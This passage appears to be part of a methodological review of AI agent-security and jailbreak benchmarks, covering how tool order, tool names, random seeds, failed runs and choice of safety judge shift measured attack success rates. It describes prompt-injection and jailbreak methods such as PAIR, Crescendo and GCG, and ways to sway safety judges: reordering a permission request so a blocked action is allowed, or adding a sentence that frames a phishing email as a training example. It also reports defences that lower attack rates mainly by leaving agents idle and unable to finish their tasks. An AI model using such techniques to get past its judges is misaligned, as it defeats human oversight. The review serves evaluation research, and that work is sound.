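The same question arises for tool names. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, replaced names such as DNSPoisoning with neutral ones such as DNSConfiguration and kept the tool order fixed. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent never refused. The ASR rose from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A name is part of the content, since the agent may infer from it what the tool does. But a real attacker can easily pick a harmless-sounding name, so the original names probably make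 these agents look safer than they are. It is less clear that removing the threatening words themselves caused the increase. The team tried to write neutral names that matched the originals in form and still described the same function, but only 10 of 32 passed a blind check, and the team dropped the experiment.

The benchmark step that creates the set also causes a larger problem, because it adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan even if the agent did not select it. When Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, let GPT-4o choose freely from all the tools, including the attackers', the ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. They advise against using the benchmark's figures at all. Their objection does not undermine the finding about order, but the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how often such attacks would work on a deployed agent.

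### Influence and the attribution margin

Bounite and Iklassov propose Testing Attribution of Reported Effects (TARE), a method for deciding whether content-free state could explain a reported effect. TARE is based on influence, the share of cases whose verdict differs between two runs of the same system when only the content-free state changes. When comparing two systems, they add the two influences to get a margin.

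Their main example is the weak defence mentioned earlier, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 4.5 points at one seed and 1.8 at another. Known as the sandwich defence, it repeats the user's task after every tool result. Changing the seed changed 59 of 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the margin is

(59 + 44) / 400 = 25.8 points

Each changed verdict moves an ASR by a quarter of a point. If all 59 changes had gone one way and all 44 the other, the difference between the systems would have shifted by 25.8 points, which is the margin. TARE attributes an effect to the defence only if the effects at both seeds exceed this margin, and here both are well below it.

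This test is very demanding because it assumes that every changed verdict works against the effect, whereas changes between random seeds mostly cancel out. On Qwen3-32B, the sandwich defence lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 18.5 and 16.0 points, and that agent's ASR varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. Most people would call this a clear effect, but both reductions are smaller than the 21.0-point margin the test requires to attribute them to the defence.

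The assumption is more reasonable for settings that someone chooses. Sorting the list moved 84 of the 93 changed verdicts in the same direction, so a team that wants its defence to look good could pick a favourable order. It could also publish only its best seed. The margin is therefore a sensible standard for results from anyone with a stake in the outcome, but it is too strict for runs in which nobody picked the seed.

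Passing the test is also not a guarantee, because it rules out only states that change no more verdicts than the measured ones did. For example, instructional prevention, a defence that wraps the task in a warning, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 23.0 and 21.2 points. Both reductions exceed the margin of 20.2, so the effect passes. If the margin is instead calculated from the largest influence found between any two of the undefended agent's seeds, it rises to 22.5 and the effect fails, because the 21.2-point reduction is now too small.

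TARE attributes an effect in five of 18 combinations of agent and defence. Many published effects are far smaller than any of these. The benchmark's paper reports 39 single-run results for three defences. Bounite and Iklassov calculate a median change of 2.75 points across these results, and 32 of the 39 changes are no larger than the 5 points that the seed alone produced for Llama-3.1-8B. The models differ, so this does not prove any particular result wrong, but readers cannot tell which results would hold with another seed.

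### Random orders that a team can repeat

Shuffling the tools separately for each case, in a way another team can reproduce, is a better remedy than sorting them. The evaluator draws a long random number, called the key. For each case, the program computes a code for each tool from the key, the case's identifier and the tool's content, then lists the tools in order of their codes. The same key always gives the same orders, and neither the hash seed nor the naming style affects them.

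With a fixed key, changing the seed altered none of the seven agents' verdicts, as intended. Under the original set order, changing the seed had altered between 7 and 59 of each agent's 400 verdicts.

A different key still changes some verdicts (13.6% on average for Llama-3.1-8B), so the team should average over several keys. These averages are steadier than averages over hash seeds, since this agent's ASR had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across keys and 2.1 across seeds. This is probably because one hash seed orders the tools in every case. The 40 cases in a scenario share their ordinary tools, so a seed that puts those tools late in the list does so in many cases at once. Separate shuffles make the tools' positions independent across cases.

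A team could still try many keys and publish the best one. To prevent this, Bounite and Iklassov suggest taking the key from a public source of random numbers, or publishing a fingerprint of it before the runs. They did neither for their own keys, but did draw them at random and release them with the results.

Averaging also gives a better estimate of the sandwich defence's effect. In the earlier comparison under eight matched keys, the defence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR by 4.8 points on average and by at least 3.5 under every key. If the defence had no effect, the chance of all eight differences having the same sign would be 0.8%, or 1.6% after correcting for testing two agents. The test found no clear effect on the other agent, Qwen3.5-9B.

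This does not contradict the margin test. The matched runs show that the defence lowers the ASR on average over random orders. The margin test checks whether a hostile choice of state could reverse the sign of the effect, and it cannot rule that out for an effect this small. Running eight keys for each version took between 8 and 38 hours of GPU time, depending on the model, which most teams can manage.

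Even so, a well-measured difference may not carry over to another team's set-up. Zhang, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 5.5% for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B agent and 9.5% with the sandwich defence, so the defence raised ASR in their test, the opposite of Bounite and Iklassov's result. Bounite and Iklassov's undefended agent had an ASR of 36.2% at the first seed, and 29.5% even with the tool list reverse-sorted. Tool order cannot explain a gap that large, so something else must differ between the two set-ups, perhaps the wording of the attack or how each team served the model.

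### Judges and the order of evidence

The order of the input's parts also affects language-model judges. Some agents have to ask a judge for permission before they act. Bounite and Iklassov took 98 such requests from τ²-bench, a benchmark of conversational agents. Each request contained a policy, a conversation and a proposed tool call, in a format where the order of the parts has no meaning. The judge could allow the action, block it or refer it to the user.

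Seven judges received each request in up to eleven orders, with the wording unchanged. Six of them gave at least two different decisions on 17% to 91% of the requests, and the seventh did so on 7%. Trying more orders gives a decision more chances to change, so comparisons between two presentations are easier to interpret. For the six judges, two random orders led to different decisions 7% to 47% of the time, while two identical presentations did so at most 2.8% of the time.

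Of the requests it did not allow in the standard order, each of the six judges allowed between 71% and 86% in at least one random order. This is a security problem because whoever submits a request usually also assembles it, so they can choose the order. The requests came without correct answers, so the experiment shows that the judges were inconsistent but not which decisions were mistakes.

One remedy is to show the judge the parts in three random orders and accept its decision only if all three agree. Two independent evaluations of the same request then contradicted each other at most 2% of the time, compared with 3% to 47% when the judge saw one order. But the judge gave no decision on 5% to 65% of requests, which a person would have to handle. Sorting the parts once takes less computation and stops the requester from choosing the order, but it doesn't reveal when a decision depends on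 the order.

In the recommender tests by Hu and colleagues, the judge's input also has several parts, including the list of planted concepts. The judge's task is narrower and may be less sensitive to order, but shuffling the concept list on a sample of memories would be an easy way to check.

### Failed runs that look secure

Agent Security Bench scores each attack only as a success or a failure, so a crashed run counts as a failed attack. Bounite and Iklassov discovered the effect by accident when they launched four runs with software that sent two opening system messages, which Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B do not accept. The server rejected all 400 requests in each run, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%.

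People are likely to question a perfect score, but partial failures are harder to spot. When Mistral-Nemo-12B was tested with Delimiters, a defence that puts markers around the user's task, the server rejected 71 of the 400 defended cases. With all 400 cases counted, the defence appeared to have almost no effect on the attack success rate (ASR), which was 30.0% with it and 30.5% without. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6%.

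TARE gives such cases a third verdict, inconclusive. The conclusive cases may not be typical, so a report should also give the range of ASRs possible once the inconclusive cases are counted. The defended run had 120 successes in 329 conclusive cases. If all 71 inconclusive attacks had failed, the ASR would be 30.0%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 47.8%.

Karamchandani and colleagues used the same idea to check their result for Claude Haiku 4.5, where 4.1% of runs failed with the original names and 5.9% with the neutral ones. Neutral names raised the ASR by 13.2 points when failed runs were dropped, by 12.0 when they were counted as failed attacks, and by 13.9 when they were counted as successes. The conclusion does not depend on how failed runs are counted, and showing this takes one extra line in a table.

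### Agents that stop acting

If an agent receives the request but makes no tool call, the attack was tested and failed. But a defence can get this result by stopping the agent from doing anything, including its job. The overall ASR is the share of cases in which the agent acts, multiplied by the ASR among those cases. The next table uses figures from the first seed to split three of the effects that TARE attributed into these two factors.

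| Agent and defence | Cases with a tool call (%) | ASR when the agent acts (%) | Overall ASR (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | 94.6 → 40.8 | 32.8 → 11.9 | 31.0 → 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 80.8 → 44.2 | 24.5 → 26.0 | 19.8 → 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 50.2 → 82.5 | 19.4 → 33.6 | 9.7 → 27.7 |

With Mistral-Nemo-12B, the drop in activity alone would have lowered the ASR to about 13%, accounting for roughly two thirds of the improvement. The individual cases are consistent with this estimate, since 76 of the 110 attacks that the defence stopped ended without any tool call. For Qwen3.5-9B, inactivity explains the whole drop in ASR. For Qwen3-8B, the same defence made the agent more active and more vulnerable.

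The middle column compares different sets of cases before and after a defence, because the defence changes which cases the agent acts in. If the cases where it stops acting are mostly ones where an attack would have worked, the ASR among the remaining cases falls even if the agent is no better at resisting attacks in them.

Under instructional prevention, the share of user tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed fell from 50.5% to 17.0%. Under the sandwich defence, it rose slightly, from 50.5% to 54.8%, and none of the attacks that this defence stopped ended with the model inactive. The sandwich defence's small effect is arguably the more useful of the two.

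Inactivity can distort comparisons between models as well. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR (19.0%) of the 13 models in Zhang, Huang and colleagues' results, but it also completed none of its tasks when there was no attack.

Other benchmarks separate safety from incompetence in different ways. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents that operate Android apps, excludes cases in which the agent never reached the planted content. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of phone-use agents, keeps a separate outcome for agents that take no relevant action. Avoiding that outcome correlated strongly with general ability (0.906), which supports treating the outcome as a sign of incompetence. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit files, adds a score that is high only if the agent both does harmless work and avoids harmful changes.

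Leaving out cases where the agent never meets the attack is the fairest way to measure how it behaves once it does. But two agents are then scored on different cases, and the weaker one may be scored only on easy ones. A report that gives the number of cases for each outcome lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

### Hosted models and other benchmarks

The evidence on hash seeds comes mostly from one benchmark. InjecAgent lists its tools in a fixed order, and a new seed changed none of 397 verdicts. In AgentDojo, the seed can affect what the agent sees in only 35 of 726 cases, and it changed 6 of those verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect of an arbitrary setting therefore depends on the test program's code, and a figure from one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

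Hosted commercial models pose a further difficulty, because identical reruns of the two Gemini models changed 13.8% and 8.1% of their verdicts. A new seed changed less than 8.1% for most of the downloadable models, and a seed effect of that size would be indistinguishable from the variation between identical reruns. Bounite and Iklassov therefore could not determine how much the seed matters for the Gemini models.

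Counting changed verdicts is a poor way to detect an effect of tool order. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time with one tool order and 60% with another. Two runs with the first order disagree half the time, and so do two runs with different orders. The count is the same even though the second order raises the attack success rate by ten points. A team that uses a hosted model should instead run each order several times and compare the average success rates.

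Repeatable results can depend on arbitrary settings in many parts of a recommender simulation. If the program sorts films by title or identifier before showing them to a user agent, and the attackers' films tend to come first, the attack gets an advantage that identical reruns would not reveal. Running the simulation again with the list reversed would expose it.

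## How much does the choice of judge change the result?

Two judges can give very different results on the same saved outputs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, compared two candidate judges for a large test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the newer GPT-5.2 judged the same 190 turns from conversations between an automated attacker and six chat models, with the same instructions at temperature 0. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of the turns as compliance with a harmful request, compared with 4.7% for GPT-5.2.

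GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 agreed on 83.7% of the turns and gave different labels to the other 31. In 17 of these, they disagreed about labels milder than compliance, such as whether a refusal was direct or indirect. In the other 14, GPT-4o chose compliance and GPT-5.2 chose something milder. The reverse never happened, so the differences did not cancel out as they partly do between reruns. GPT-4o labelled 23 turns as compliance, compared with 9 for GPT-5.2.

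Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 because it was stricter about what counts as compliance and because GPT-4o was also the attacker and one of the tested models. The 4.7% figure may still be inaccurate, because when the researchers labelled a sample of outputs themselves, they agreed with only 58% of GPT-5.2's compliance labels.

A gap between judges on single turns can become much larger over whole conversations. In this test, an attack succeeds if the judge gives the compliance label to any of up to ten turns. If turns were independent and had the rates above, 72% of conversations would succeed with GPT-4o as judge and 38% with GPT-5.2. Real turns are not independent, and the 190 turns were not a representative sample, so these figures only illustrate how the gap can grow.

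The judge can also influence the outputs. The PAIR attack rewrites its prompt according to the judge's score, and every attack stops once the judge labels a response as compliance. Relabelling saved conversations with a different judge therefore captures only part of the effect of changing the judge, because a new run with that judge would produce different conversations.

### Easy cases hide disagreement

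Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with WildGuard, a smaller model trained specifically to detect harmful content. The two agreed on whether the tested model had complied in 98.3% of 1,175 answers to direct harmful requests. However, a judge that labelled every answer safe would have agreed about 97% of the time, because the tested models complied with only about 3% of these requests.

On 290 turns from the multi-turn attacks, agreement fell to 62.1%. WildGuard labelled 59% of these responses harmful, while GPT-5.2 labelled 35% as compliance and another 34% as partial compliance. A team that checks a new judge only on plain requests and refusals may therefore learn little about how it will label responses to a real attack.

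Rule-based judges differ even more in what they look for. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a framework for testing jailbreaks on 49 models, with both rule-based and language-model judges. They explain that such rules often check only whether an answer begins with a refusal. An evasive answer without a stock refusal phrase can count as a successful attack, while an apology followed by harmful instructions can count as a failed one. Their language-model judge scores each answer, and only the maximum score of 10 counts as a successful attack. In a usage example, which may be invented, one answer gets 10 from GPT-4o and 3 from a Qwen model, so the attack counts as successful only when GPT-4o is the judge. They conclude that disagreement between judges adds nontrivial variance to safety assessments.

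### Language models and purpose-built classifiers

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent comparison, gave the same material to five general language models, several purpose-built classifiers, and Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for preset questions and writes no text. Each condition had 100 cases. The table shows results before the researchers attacked the judges.

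| Judge | Harmful requests flagged (%) | Harmless requests flagged (%) | Planted instructions detected (%) | Phishing emails detected (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev | 79 | 27 | 97 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 15 | 95 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 17 | 97 | 61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88 | 12 | 98 | 79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81 | 9 | 98 | 77 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89 | 12 | 98 | 81 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | – | 30 | 52 |
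| Prompt Guard 2 86M | – | – | 64 | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | – | – | 11 | – |

All the general models found nearly every planted instruction, so the choice among them hardly matters for that task. For phishing, the count ranges from 61 to 81 emails depending on the model. When Li and colleagues sent identical inputs again, the language models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their decisions, which is too little to explain the largest gaps. The gap between 64% and 77% is less certain because there were only 100 emails, although every judge read the same ones.

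No fixed adjustment would convert one judge's results into another's. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 both flagged 81% of the harmful requests, but GLM-5.2 detected 16 more phishing emails. Llama Guard 3 gave identical verdicts in a second run on the emails, but it missed almost half of the phishing. Its low score on planted instructions is less surprising, since its developers trained it to sort content into fixed categories of harm.

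These judges read requests, tool results and emails, not an attacked model's responses, so the percentages are not attack success rates. Text written to mislead a judge can also change its verdicts considerably. Adding one sentence that presented the email as a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught.

### Where partial help ends

Much of the disagreement concerns answers that give some help but not everything the attacker wanted. Wang and colleagues label full and partial compliance separately, with partial compliance meaning incomplete help that someone could still act on. The number of answers near the boundary between the two depends on the attack. The table gives the share of conversations that GPT-5.2 judged to have reached each level, averaged over the six tested models.

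| Attack | Full compliance (%) | Full or partial compliance (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| PAIR, which keeps rewriting a single prompt | 74.8 | 92.9 |
| Crescendo, which starts harmlessly and escalates | 28.5 | 72.6 |
| Violent Durian, which uses pressure and false authority | 27.5 | 36.2 |

A judge that counts partial help as success would raise Crescendo's success rate by 44 points but Violent Durian's by 9. The choice of judge therefore matters most for attacks that produce many borderline answers.

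Human labellers also disagree about what counts as full compliance. When two of them sorted 50 outputs into full compliance and everything else, their kappa was 0.56. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement between judges comes from an ambiguous definition, so a more capable model will not necessarily remove it.

### The safety definition in the prompt

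Evaluators usually give the judge a written policy, and its wording may affect the verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this by rewriting the policy, keeping the records of agents' actions fixed, and asking each judge whether the agent had behaved safely.

Some rewrites kept the meaning and changed only the grammar, the vocabulary or the position of exceptions. Three people had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. Weng and colleagues ran every original prompt three times and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between those runs, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation. Another test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

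| Judge | Changed on rerun (%) | Extra changes after equivalent rewording (points) | Changed from strict to lenient policy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

The first two columns of figures are based on 500 records for GPT-5.4-mini and 200 to 245 for each of the other judges. The last column is based on 200 records per judge. The middle column averages three kinds of rewrite. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts. Weng and colleagues report this as the maximum, but their results also show 10.4% for Gemini after changes in grammar.

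The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning usually had an effect of a few points. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes in policy as to real ones. The effect of wording is still enough to distort a comparison between two systems whose rates differ by 3 points, if the two evaluations used different wordings.

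GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts when the policy was reworded than on identical reruns. Weng and colleagues still criticize it because 31% of the verdicts it changed between equivalent policies were on clear cases. Ordinary variation between runs may explain most of those changes, since rewording did not increase the total.

Switching the judge to another model had a larger effect than rewording. Depending on the pair, two judges gave different verdicts on 12% to 37% of the same records. Disagreement is probably less common in everyday use, because half of the records from one of the two datasets were cases that people label differently under strict and lenient rules.

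Judges may also apply their own standard of safety instead of the policy they are given. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges with five seeds each, mainly on user requests. One altered policy made every mention of sexual content unsafe and every mention of self-harm safe. Another made even neutral information about any listed topic unsafe. On 779 items in four languages, these policies should have changed more than 15% of the judges' verdicts, but they changed about 5%. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Removing the policy changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points, which suggests that the judges barely used it.

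Most judges could follow an unfamiliar rule if it had nothing to do with ordinary safety. When the policy defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges classified every case correctly. The Claude models and a small model, Tiny Aya, misclassified 15% to 45% of requests that were harmful in the usual sense but had nothing to do with sports. Judges changed more than twice as many verdicts under the altered policies when the two classes were called 1 and 2 instead of safe and unsafe. This suggests that they could apply much of the policy but tended to revert to what they had learned in training.

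This seems inconsistent with Weng and colleagues' finding that judges responded strongly to lenient policies. The results probably differ because a lenient policy keeps the same categories and only requires more tolerance, whereas Alloula and colleagues asked judges to reverse some of their usual verdicts. A judge that passes a test with stricter or looser wording may therefore still fail to apply an unusual definition.

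### Writing style and distorted text

A judge may also perform worse on one model's answers than on another's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites an older example in which two judges often mistook a safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Attacks can have a similar effect. Some add strings of meaningless characters to the prompt, and the model may reply with confused text that only looks helpful.

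*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests these effects with 6,642 human labels. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, the public collection that Larsen also used, and applied five attack methods to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated each answer from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or above, which include partial compliance, counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 ratings by outside labellers and agreed with 95% of those ratings on whether the answer was harmful.

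They then compared four specialized judges with the human labels on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did little better than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of the answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the score threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't help much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a randomly chosen harmful Llama answer above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

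The finding that judges are hardly better than chance applies only to answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled only those. This excluded the many plain refusals that any judge gets right, as well as any harmful answers that StrongREJECT had missed. The four judges were poor at telling StrongREJECT's correct flags from its false ones, but their accuracy on all outputs would presumably be much higher. The weakness still matters because an attack success rate depends on the flagged answers.

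It is also unclear how often StrongREJECT itself was wrong, because the paper's counts and percentages conflict. The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives these as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. People therefore considered 22% of the flagged answers harmful if the counts are correct, or 78% if the percentages are. The counts fit better with the paper's statement that the number of answers fell as the harm rating rose.

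Some of a judge's apparent mistakes may be differences in definition. The human labellers looked for willingness to help, so they could call an answer harmful even if its instructions would not work. A judge that counts only workable instructions as harmful would label such an answer differently, perhaps with good reason.

Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem, because a majority vote can reduce independent errors, but the four judges here often made the same ones. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Three of them were only 17% to 30% accurate on answers that all the other judges had misclassified. Even on the 41 requests that the judges handled best, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, average accuracy was 70%.

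### How judges compare with other sources of error

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026, first circulated in March 2025) argue in *Position* that unreliable judges, along with small datasets and inconsistent attack software, often make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

Public safety datasets typically have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many studies use a subset. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That interval does not account for the judge's bias, which a larger dataset would not reduce.

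They also tested the same model with GCG, a well-known attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. Across several reasonable combinations of prompt format, character filter and numerical precision, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, reduced it to 47%. Changing the judge is therefore one of several choices that can move a result by more than ten points, so a different judge does not necessarily explain a gap between two laboratories' results.

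Later work has tested several of these complaints. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined the judges, but it was not fully independent of the position paper because Leo Schwinn worked on both. Weng and colleagues tested the wording of policies, and Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges can apply a different idea of harm. The evidence from hash seeds supports the point about implementation details. Small samples remain common. The audit with human labels used 100 requests, and Li and colleagues used 100 cases per condition. These studies also do not resolve the position paper's concern that models may have seen the test requests, or similar ones, during training.

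### Do rankings survive a change of judge?

A common defence of imperfect judges is that they shift every rate in the same direction and leave the order unchanged. This is true under a specific condition. Suppose a judge flags a share *t* of truly harmful outputs and a share *f* of harmless ones. If the true success rate is *p*, the expected measured rate is

*f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*

The measured rates rank systems correctly, apart from random error, if the judge flags the same share of harmful outputs (*t*) and the same share of harmless ones (*f*) for every system, and *t* is greater than *f*. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where *t* and *f* differ between two systems. Attacks succeed 50% of the time on both, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful outputs and 16% of harmless ones from the first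 system, but 90% and 30% from the second.

Those error rates can also reverse the order of the two systems. If the true rates were 55% for the first system and 45% for the second, the judge would report 49% for the first and 57% for the second. Neither reporting a single overall accuracy figure nor using the same judge for both systems would reveal the problem. In practice, whether the ranking stays correct depends on how large the true gap is and how similar the systems' outputs are.

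The large gaps in the results of Wang and colleagues remain whether the count is strict or includes partial help. PAIR is the most effective attack under both counts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most resistant model against all three attacks. But Crescendo and Violent Durian, which look equally effective under the strict count, are 36 points apart under the lenient one. For requests from AdvBench, Violent Durian is slightly ahead of Crescendo under the strict count (27% to 25%) but far behind under the lenient one (36% to 77%).

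Two models also swap order under Crescendo. Qwen3-Omni complied fully in 34% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 27%, but counting partial compliance raises the figures to 79% and 83%. With about 200 conversations per model, both gaps could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 was the judge throughout, so these comparisons show only the effect of changing the threshold. Another judge could also make different mistakes on different models.

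*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a clearer reversal. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the automated judge, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted each attack's rate for the share of flagged answers that people considered harmful. Best-of-N makes many small changes to a request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful, with up to 10,000 tries per request in this study. Each try is another chance for the judge to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless answers is 63%, compared with 0.1% for an attack that tries only once.

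Weng and colleagues offer some evidence that rankings are stable. When they ranked individual records by safety score under the original and reworded policies, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.94. However, each comparison used the same judge and ranked single records, so it doesn't establish whether different judges would rank whole systems similarly. Between 2.9% and 7.4% of the records also switched between pass and fail.

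### Judges of recommender memories

All these studies used requests, chat answers or records of single agents. A comparable audit of judges that read the memories of recommender agents is hard to find, so it is unclear how far the error rates above apply to the tests by Hu and colleagues.

Their judge has an easier task in one respect, because it is given the concepts the attackers planted and does not have to decide what is harmful in general. If the planted concept is an ordinary film genre, the task resembles the ball-sports rule that most judges followed. A concept involving violence or self-harm might be harder to judge, because the judge's own safety standards could interfere.

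Judges may still disagree about whether a planted phrase counts as contamination when, after several rewrites, it survives only as a vague preference. With 75 benign user agents, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 would change five or six verdicts.

The judge can also bias comparisons between a defended and an undefended system, because a defence that shortens or rephrases memories changes the text the judge reads. If the judge then misses more of the remaining contamination, the defence will look better than it is. A team that saves the memories can check whether the measured benefit depends on the judge by relabelling both systems' memories with a second judge, without running the simulation again. In the example with 75 benign users and 75 benign films, relabelling the final turn takes 150 calls per run.

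## What must be known about a judge before its verdicts can be reused?

Relabelling saved memories with a second judge shows whether a result depends on the judge, but not which judge is right. To find that out, a team has to check whether each judge gives the same verdict when it labels the same memory twice, and how often its verdicts are wrong. Other teams also need the judge's full set-up to run it themselves.

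### Calling the same judge twice

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested aisev, an open-source safety evaluation program from the Japan AI Safety Institute. The institute advises developers and providers on assessing whether their systems are safe (Japan AISI, 2026), so a verdict from aisev could plausibly affect whether a product goes ahead.

The program calls its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the boundary switched between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50% on a single item. When an item's verdicts split roughly evenly, any one of them carries almost no information.

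Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the switching but did not end it. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, some with a setting that lets the model pick only the most probable token. One or two of the seven borderline items still switched. The rounding effects that make chat models vary at temperature 0 could explain this.

The result comes from only seven items, all borderline, so it does not show how often a judge flips in general. If 5% of a test's items were borderline and flipped at the same rate, two out of seven, only about 1% of its items would be unstable. Even among borderline items, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 4% and 71%. The study is still good evidence that temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable verdicts.

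Temperature is also disappearing as an option. According to OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting and ignores it. A developer confirms in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a support thread for the code editor Cursor, that Amazon's Bedrock service rejects any request to the same model that includes a temperature. The same code can therefore run through OpenRouter but fail through Bedrock. A report that gives the judge's temperature as 0 may describe a setting that had no effect.

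*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) left the temperature unset to observe models as users encounter them. It acknowledges that providers may not disclose their defaults and may change them without notice. Leaving the temperature unset is reasonable for the system under test, but not for a judge, because the test isn't meant to measure the judge's everyday behaviour.

A low temperature would not remove every inconsistency in a judge's verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), when a small Qwen3 model compared hard pairs of answers, its instability score was 0.378 or 0.379 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9.

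Fixing the seed has a different weakness, which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call fixed randomness. The same draw comes back every time, but that single draw may be unusual. They had three judges choose the best of five answers to each question, and repeated this 100 times with different seeds. Agreement among the three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across repetitions. Half of the repetitions fell between 0.395 and 0.469, so the extremes exaggerate the problem, but a team that fixes one seed cannot tell whether its draw is typical.

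### What repeated calls can and cannot fix

The alternative is to call the judge several times on each item and keep all the answers. Suppose a judge labels a memory contaminated 80% of the time. Two single calls agree 68% of the time, while two majority votes of five calls each agree 89% of the time. If the judge is split evenly, voting does not make agreement more likely, and marking the item as unstable is more accurate. If the judge gives a verdict 5% of the time, there is still a 36% chance that 20 calls will all miss it.

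Voting can also change the contamination rate. Suppose the judge labels each of 100 ambiguous memories contaminated 40% of the time. With one call per memory, the expected contamination rate is 40%. With a majority vote of five, it is 32%, and with very many calls it approaches 0, because each memory is labeled contaminated in fewer than half of its calls. Averaging the labels instead keeps the expected rate at 40% for any number of calls. Both methods are defensible, but two teams with the same judge and the same memories could report rates eight points apart because one used a single call per memory and the other took a majority vote of five.

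A judge's average scores over many items are steadier than its single verdicts. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to score answers for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Raising the temperature increased the variance of scores for individual answers about tenfold, but the correlation between the average score and the intended level of sycophancy stayed near 0.88. The answers came from seven deliberately different levels of sycophancy, which are presumably easier to rank than two similar recommenders.

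### Agreement with itself and with people

A judge can give the same wrong verdict on every run. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers at temperature 0 and collected about 541,000 judgments. In most of the tests, the judge had to choose the better of two answers. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. But when the team showed each pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time with Qwen and 62.5% with Gemini. Without a position preference, each would win half the time.

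Agreement with people is best reported as kappa, which allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Larsen's refusal tests, two judges gave the same label 89.0% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.62. This implies that they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance, mostly because so many answers were plain refusals.

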